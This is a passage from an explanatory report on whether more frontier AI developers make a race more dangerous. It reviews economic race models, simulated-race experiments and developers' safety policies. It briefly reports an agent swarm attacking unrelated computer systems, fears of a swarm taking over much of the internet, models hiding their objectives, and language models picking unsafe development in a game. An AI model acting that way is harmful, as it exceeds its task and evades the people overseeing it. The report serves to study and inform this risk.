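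Wanting two suppliers also affected safety decisions. In February 2026 NASA classified the 2024 Starliner test as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and admitted that its wish for two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions during and after the flight. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter from the agency's administrator, reports that managers had gone through more than thirty scheduled launch attempts without fully understanding an earlier thruster problem, and that witnesses described a belief that the programme's management could succeed only if Starliner launched. Nelson's calculation omits this kind of risk because his air force loses nothing by dropping a poor design.

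Two contracts also don't guarantee two independent suppliers. NASA's working cargo craft come from SpaceX and Northrop Grumman, but both currently reach the station on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, so grounding the Falcon 9 would stop both. NASA also hired two companies to make new spacesuits and lost one within two years, according to Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG*.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

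AI developers are seeking large advances, but they are only partly uncertain about the best approach. The leading language models all go through pre-training and then post-training, so their developers are mostly exploring variations on one recipe. They spend so much on experiments because they are unsure about the details.

Much of this experimentation follows Nelson's advice, since a developer tries ideas on small models and uses only the best in a large one. But each company makes this selection separately. Nobody compares the small models of five companies and pays to scale up only the best, so all five train at full scale.

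In the fighter example, an air force that finished two designs regardless of the tests would expect to pay $180 million instead of $88 million, and would still wait 50.8 months for the first finished aircraft. Compared with a single design, it would get an aircraft 7.2 months sooner for an extra $90 million, or $12.5 million a month. AI costs differ from those of fighters, but in both cases prototypes save money only if the sponsor stops the weaker projects early.

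Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* also allows for fully developing and testing several systems before awarding a production contract to the one with the best combination of performance and cost. That makes most sense when production costs far more than development. AI customers make a similar choice among finished models, and competition for their business may bring them better or cheaper ones. But research is one of a frontier developer's largest expenses, and the developer has already spent that money by the time customers choose.

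The weakest part of the case for parallel research is the assumption that developers' efforts are independent. Rival models built with the same recipe and data can share a flaw, and when they do, Nelson's second prototype is no longer worth its cost.

Market rewards probably encourage this similarity. Several companies with comparable models earn billions of dollars a year, so the market is not winner-take-all. By Letina's reasoning, a developer has less need to try an unusual approach when it can still make money from a success it shares with competitors. A severe price war would change that, though it could also drive some developers out of the market.

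Companies and society also value time differently. Society benefits once anyone produces a useful model, but a developer worries about falling behind its rivals. It might pay a great deal to release a model one month before a competitor releases one just as good. Its customers gain at most a month's use of the model, so the earlier release is worth less to everyone else than the developer is willing to pay for it.

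### When the aim is a safe model

Nelson's air force can tell a good design from a poor one after 20 months, but a hidden flaw in an AI model is one that the developer's tests have missed. If test flights didn't show which design was better, the air force would have to choose between its two prototypes at random, and would expect to pay $100 million and wait 58 months. The second prototype would add $10 million without improving the result. Building more models helps people find a safe one only if evaluators can recognise it and deployers act on the evaluators' findings.

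The air force also doesn't use the designs it rejects, whereas rival AI models remain in use together. If five models each have an independent 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 41%. If one flawed model is enough to cause a disaster, the outcome depends on the worst of the five, so Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that society gains from the best no longer applies.

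Scherer's sequence becomes more attractive when safety matters more than speed. Developers could study one model's failures before building the next, and the delay would do less harm than a serious accident. But a company can hardly choose to wait on its own if its customers will leave for a faster rival.

Research into safety methods fits Nelson's conditions much better than training complete models does. Nobody knows which methods will work, researchers can test many of them cheaply on small or existing models, and every developer can adopt one that succeeds. These are good reasons to fund many approaches at once, and to publish the failures so that others don't repeat them. Funding many approaches does not by itself require many frontier lineages, although researchers would want to try a method on more than one lineage before relying on it.

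A second lineage kept as insurance has to work before the first one fails, as SpaceX's capsule did. A government that pays for a backup should also expect the pressure NASA felt over Starliner, because officials who have promised to keep two suppliers will find it hard to reject one, even when its test results are bad.

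## Does each added competitor make the race more dangerous in theory?

In most formal models of AI races, adding a competitor makes a disaster more likely. Each developer then has more rivals to beat and bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates. The models differ in how much danger each extra developer adds, and in some cases adding one reduces the danger.

These models calculate how fast developers would go, given assumptions about what those developers want and know. They are not forecasts, and their results are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

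### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

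A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when *µ* is low, a team can easily win by cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount *d*:

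1. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*.
2. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *e* times the safety level. The expected gain is therefore *d* × *e* × (safety level)/*µ*.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *d*. The expected loss is *d*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

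If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and its AI would work with probability *p*. To overtake it, the second team would have to accept a probability below *p* − *D*. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *p*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile once *p* is *D*/*e* or less. The leader can be that safe without giving the second team a reason to overtake, but no safer, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

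With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in all three columns, and mostly rises with information too. But more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut safety here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When skill matters less (*µ* = 2) and enmity is the same, the risk rises from 19% with two teams to 44% with five.

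The finding about information depends on this model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) modelled a two-player race in which luck also plays a part. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads nearly always decide the winner. Otherwise, public information often makes the race safer, because players who learn that they are far apart compete less.

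### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats safety as something that uses up resources, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors treat it as something that slows a team down. In the 2026 model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, splitting it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

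They also found that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

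For example, suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200, and otherwise brings the winner 100. Winning the race has an expected value of 60 − 80, or −20. But a firm that quits still expects to lose 80, because a rival will build AGI instead. If four equal firms race, each has a 25% chance of the winner's expected gain of 60, so each expects −65. Staying in is better than quitting, even though all four would prefer that nobody built AGI. (The example assumes that the risk stays the same when one firm leaves.)

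*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy its AI, and a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

The critical number also matters for policies that limit or subsidise computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, extra resources can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of them on safety, but they make it more dangerous when the number is above it.

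### When a laboratory would accept a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much a month's delay must improve safety before a lab in a race will accept it. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

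A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a business worth *B* and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth *P*. A lab that arrives before its rivals has a better chance of winning the prize, which is called a first-mover advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons to expect this advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improves the model, a better model speeds up work on its successor, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch.

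Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up over the whole takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. Delay can reduce the hazard because safety researchers learn more before each stronger model arrives. The condition uses five symbols:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses with each month of waiting.
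- *k* is the sensitivity of the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(*k*).
- *s* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, *P*/(*P* + *NB*).
- *V* is the value of a month, meaning the hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every lab delayed.

Suppose all the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier:

1. Each lab accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so its extra speed adds *V*/*N*.
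2. It gains *r* by getting its payoff a month sooner.
3. Its chance of winning the prize rises by about *k*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Compared with what it already expects to earn, *P*/*N* + *B*, this is a gain of *k*(*N* − 1)*s*/*N*.
4. It stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the two gains: *V*/*N* = *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*/*N*.
5. Multiplying by *N* gives *V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*.

A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept it whenever *V* was at least *r*, because they would count the whole hazard and a shared delay would not change anyone's chance of the prize.

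The gap between these two thresholds is the sum of (*N* − 1)*r* and *k*(*N* − 1)*s*. The first term comes from the hazard externality, which is the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that it therefore ignores. The second comes from the contest for the prize. Both terms increase with the number of labs. The prize's share *s* falls as *N* rises, but more slowly than *N* − 1 grows.

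In Gan's main scenario there are three labs, *r* is 0.25% a month, *k* is 0.075 and *s* is 0.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. The threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, removing that much hazard lowers it by about two percentage points, and racing labs turn down a month's delay that achieves less.

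| Labs | Threshold per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a single lab, the threshold is the same as under a common rule. The second lab increases the risk most, adding 47 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The third adds 22 points and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds nothing, because four labs already spend everything on research except the 5% reserved for safety. If three developers are already racing at the frontier, most of the added risk is therefore present before a fourth joins.

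### How far to trust these numbers

Gan's figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. He took the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% probability for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the discount rate and the prize's share, and chose *k* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 75% is therefore an input to the model, which shows how that probability changes with the number of labs or the rules they follow.

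If the probability for three racing labs is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Racing is still much more dangerous than coordination, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, three labs don't choose to spend half their computing power on research at any value of *k*.

The most important assumption is probably that delay helps at all. If nobody learned anything from safety research during the takeoff period, slower development would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models. *V* would then be negative, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

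The total danger also depends on how Gan counts hazard. In his main version, the industry's hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each new lab reduces how much of it comes from the others. In another version, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. With the main scenario's values, the threshold in that version is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth lab makes the others race slightly less hard because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value.

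Research shares therefore don't have to rise with the number of labs, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. If a fourth lab joined and all four spent 50% on research, the hazard would increase by a third and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. The labs' slightly slower research offsets only part of this increase.

The second version better describes lineages that make separate mistakes, because each new lineage makes it more likely that at least one fails.

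### Restraint by one lab

A developer that worries about the race might slow down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. The effect is weaker in Gan's model. If one of three labs cuts its research share to the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

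Extra safety research also reduces risk less than it otherwise would, because labs respond to lower risk by racing harder. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs used all the remaining 75% for other research, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in his model.

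### Sharing every discovery

According to Gan, the race would disappear if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No lab could get ahead, so speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so each lab would have to take account of all the danger its research added. The labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, however many labs there were.

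Publication would achieve less in practice, because some research would stay private and a lab that delayed publishing would keep its head start until it published. Foreign rivals would also read the findings.

Sharing discoveries creates a further problem in Armstrong and his co-authors' model. Teams that share every discovery become equally capable, and when they all know this, no team has a lead it can give up to work on safety. Disaster is then certain in the model. Gan's model gives a different result because it fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, whereas Armstrong's teams can still get ahead by dropping precautions. Sharing discoveries is therefore much safer if someone also makes sure that developers keep up their safety work.

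Ending the race in this way would also make lineages less independent, because shared methods can pass on their weaknesses.

### When rivals' models are alike

Similar models can also make the race itself worse. Choi and colleagues modelled two firms that each choose between releasing a model now and testing it first. A firm that releases a safe model early keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

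Suppose two firms each have a model with a 53% chance of being unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns $100 million per period from a safe model and pays $100 million in liability for an unsafe one, which it then withdraws. Releasing now loses $6 million on average, and testing for one period would reveal any flaw. But if both models are safe, a firm that released first will have 70% of the market in the next period instead of 50%, which is worth an extra $20 million.

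If the firms' flaws are independent, there is a 22% chance that both models are safe. The expected gain from going first is $4.4 million, which is less than the $6 million loss. If the models share all their flaws, the chance that both are safe rises to 47%, and the expected gain rises to $9.4 million. Each firm then releases its untested model whatever the other does, although both would earn more by waiting. In this example, the firms release untested models once the correlation between their flaws exceeds about 0.3.

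Independent flaws don't fully prevent the race. If both firms release at once, they split the market and the expected loss, so each loses only $3 million. That is less than the $4.4 million advantage a firm would give up by letting its rival release first. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do, and if both expect a release, both release. Choi and his co-authors call this outcome a race driven by the fear of missing out.

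Similarity between models can also lead firms to wait. If two models share their flaws and testing is unreliable, a firm can best find out whether its own model is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Both firms may then delay release, each hoping the other will go first. As the chance of a flaw increases, the typical problem changes from racing to waiting too long. When the chance is very high, neither firm wants to release early anyway.

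Too much waiting here means waiting longer than would maximise the firms' combined profits. Waiting that long may be good for everyone else. Choi and his co-authors found that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, neither firm should release early unless the later period matters much more than the present.

Separate mistakes therefore weaken the incentive to release first, as well as providing insurance. But the model has only two firms, so it shows the effect of an existing rival becoming more or less similar, not the effect of a third firm joining.

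### When rivals pause without a regulator

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether two profit-seeking firms might slow down without any outside rule. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

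A firm's profits grow at a rate *a* as its own capability advances and shrink at a smaller rate *b* as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of permanent racing as a single hazard rate. If both firms start level with safety research, there are three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms race. The extra profit growth from racing is worth the risk to both.
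- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, they may race or they may keep pace with safety research. Each does what it expects the other to do, and both would earn more by going slowly.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*a*, racing forever cannot last. Even if its rival never slows down, a leader gains by easing off for a while. Keeping pace with safety research is still stable.

For example, with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a constant hazard of 0.6, the firms may or may not race. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer stable. When safety research is faster, a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it.

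Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* it deters nobody. This is probably because a leading firm here can reduce the danger by slowing down. In *Strategic Preemption*, the shared risk doesn't affect when each player acts. Once capabilities are far ahead of safety research, the leader is less likely to slow down, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

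Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If a firm can develop a model internally and reveal it only after a delay, it can build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Frontier developers do keep unreleased models, so the delay matters in practice.

### More than two rivals

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers a related race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, two firms never go beyond a certain level of danger, at which a firm left racing alone would want to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, its rival will too. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, because each can expect the remaining firms to follow until the last one stops.

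A third firm can still raise the level of danger at which firms stop. Suppose firms divide a market according to how advanced they are, and profits follow market share. In a standard contest model with *n* equally advanced firms, the percentage gain in a firm's share from moving slightly ahead is proportional to 1 − 1/*n*. This factor is one half for two firms and two thirds for three, so each of three firms would gain more from moving ahead and would accept more danger before stopping.

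Trust may be a bigger difficulty. Two firms may both race until disaster strikes if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks it sufficiently likely that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh worked this out for two firms, but a firm with several rivals has to trust all of them. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of never stopping, a firm with four rivals faces a 34% chance that at least one will never stop.

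Better monitoring doesn't always help. When firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make each wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become even faster before it encourages both to stop.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

The probability of catastrophe also depends heavily on how much more the winner gets than the losers. In Gan's three-lab scenario, halving this advantage (*k*) lowers the probability from 75% to 49%, about as much as removing one of the labs. Doubling it raises the probability to 81%, the same as adding a lab. A policy that made it easier for customers to switch suppliers could therefore reduce the risk about as much as having one fewer competitor.

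*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a number *W* between 0 and 1. The winner of a safe race gets 1, the loser gets 1 − *W*, and a racing player that wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose two equal players are both pausing, and a catastrophe counts as 0. If racing would raise a player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the player gains by breaking the pause only when *W* is above 0.9. If racing would raise the chance to 80%, the threshold is 0.4. A player that expects to do fairly well even if it loses has little reason to take the risk. Today's AI market is closer to this case than to winner-take-all.

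Winner-take-all rewards may also reduce the number of competitors. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, found that only the most competitive teams take part in such a contest, because every participant pays for its research whether or not it wins. A government that supports another lineage may therefore get a developer that makes models but doesn't compete for first place, and so has little effect on the leaders' speed.

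It also matters whether a new developer brings its own resources. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume a fixed pool of resources when they split the industry, while Gan's model gives each new lab as much computing power as the existing ones. The supply of advanced chips can't grow much within a few months, so at first a new developer mostly takes chips that others would have used. Over several years, its orders can lead manufacturers to produce more. The fixed-pool result is therefore a better guide to a new developer's immediate effect, and Gan's model is a better guide to its later effect. Danger rises in both models, but in Gan's the industry's total computing power also grows.

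Finally, these models assume that one developer's failure harms every developer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in Armstrong's model a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero. That is reasonable for a loss of control over AI, but many failures would mainly hurt one developer and its customers. A developer that bears the losses from its own failures has more reason to be careful. In Gan's model, if each lab took into account all the danger that its own research adds, the three labs would use 3.1% of their computing power for research instead of 50%. The probability of catastrophe would be 33%, still far above the 6% under a common rule, because the labs would still be competing for the prize. Choi and his co-authors likewise found that well-designed liability does not by itself stop firms from releasing too early to beat a rival.

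Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, and found that the danger increased as the loser's safety mattered more. Losing teams tend to be less capable, so they cut more corners, and each team relies on the other to be careful. Emery's version is closer to the situation in AI, where the losers' models remain in use. A new developer that never catches up can therefore add danger even if it does little to speed up the race.

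## Do developers cut safety when rivals press them?

Developers have weakened safety commitments and cited their rivals as the reason. They have also copied one another's precautions. There is much less evidence on whether one more rival makes a developer less careful. The best evidence comes from other industries, where an additional competitor has sometimes lowered quality and sometimes raised it.

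### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies online. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on.

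The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points. If the two were level, each won 50. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a player gains a lot from a single lapse in safety. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe just once, it wins outright and can expect 103 points, after allowing for a 7% chance of a setback. If both are unsafe in the same round, each can expect only 56. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is unsafe once against a safe rival can expect about 99 points.

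Of the 471 people the researchers recruited, 340 finished. Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered two predictions: that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Players were less safe in a group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this one.)

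The findings about rivals come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one. That estimate may be too high, because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered version of the analysis, which accounts for such differences, the odds were about 33% higher, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

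The effect of falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was the reverse, with each step behind lowering those odds. In simpler regressions that average over these situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose unsafe development, so the paper's title overstates its results.

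Every participant had one rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been with none, or how they would have responded to a second. It also leaves out harm to others, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Companies have boards, reputations and legal departments, and they rarely win or lose a whole market by half a step. The experiment does show that people can become less careful in response to a rival's carelessness, even when they would bear the loss themselves.

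### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

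Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the models' rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The researchers then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development, along with two features of the game that changed with the number of players.

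| Players | Points per round if all are safe | Extra points for winning alone instead of tying with everyone | GPT-5-nano, unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.33 | 67 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 0 | 75 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | −0.2 | 80 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as players joined, although the reward for pulling ahead grew. This is only weak evidence that extra rivals are harmless. Safe development also became less profitable with each added player, the prompts grew longer, and the researchers ran no matching two-player races, so they don't claim to have isolated the effect of group size.

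It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead cannot respond sensibly to falling behind. At most, these results describe how particular models act under particular prompts, and are a poor guide to how the companies that make them would behave.

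### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Company policies give more direct evidence. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities and sets the safeguards required at each level of capability. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The framework allows this exception only if OpenAI first confirms that the rival's release has changed the risk, judges that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announces the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". If every developer followed the same rule, the least careful developer's safeguards would become the minimum for all the others.

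Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, adopted on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of goals that it calls nonbinding. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

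According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic's new policy still allows a pause, but only if Anthropic is leading the frontier and the risk of catastrophe is material. A developer in second place with an equally dangerous model would not pause under these conditions.

Anthropic took the same position in June 2026. Its report *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably paused too.

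These documents establish that developers cite rivals as their reason, but not that rivals are the cause, because a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise has a strong incentive to blame its competitors. Still, Kaplan's reasoning is sound within its limits, and Gan's model of the race supports it.

### Less time for testing

Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. For the reasoning model o3, some testers had less than a week. Criddle linked the change to OpenAI's need to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge.

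OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could explain some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight. Automation doesn't help with dangers that testers find only by exploring a model for weeks. The report relied on anonymous testers at a single company, and it doesn't show how much time OpenAI would have allowed with fewer rivals or none.

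### Slowing down together or alone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

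He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

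Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that the second step needs the whole industry, and that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He promised that developers would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, but a developer that slows down alone has no such protection.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that binds everyone helps the leader by making it harder for rivals to catch up, so the proposal is less of a sacrifice than it looks.

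Anthropic's share prospectus followed in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how safe they are. Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in detail, concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. On his reading, the company's core plan is to have its AI improve the next generation, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

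A month later, Anthropic did take two steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to harm the company much.

Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter, though part of it may be bargaining, since a company can ask for a strict law and expect a weaker one. But Anthropic's willingness to wait at all on its own shows that rivals don't rule out restraint altogether.

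### Precautions that spread

Competition can also encourage developers to copy each other's safety measures. When Anthropic promised access for embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a great idea" and promised to do the same. Reece (2026) recorded his response that day in *Pacing the frontier*. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November.

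Safety policies have also spread among developers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its own framework in May 2024. Imitation explains only part of this, because the British government had asked developers to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

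Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

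This testimony comes from an executive whose company benefits if people believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the recruiting effect real but worried that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic tries to influence other companies by leading the field, which also makes them go faster. Amodei concedes this tension and maintains that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly. That somewhat weakens the argument for staying in front.

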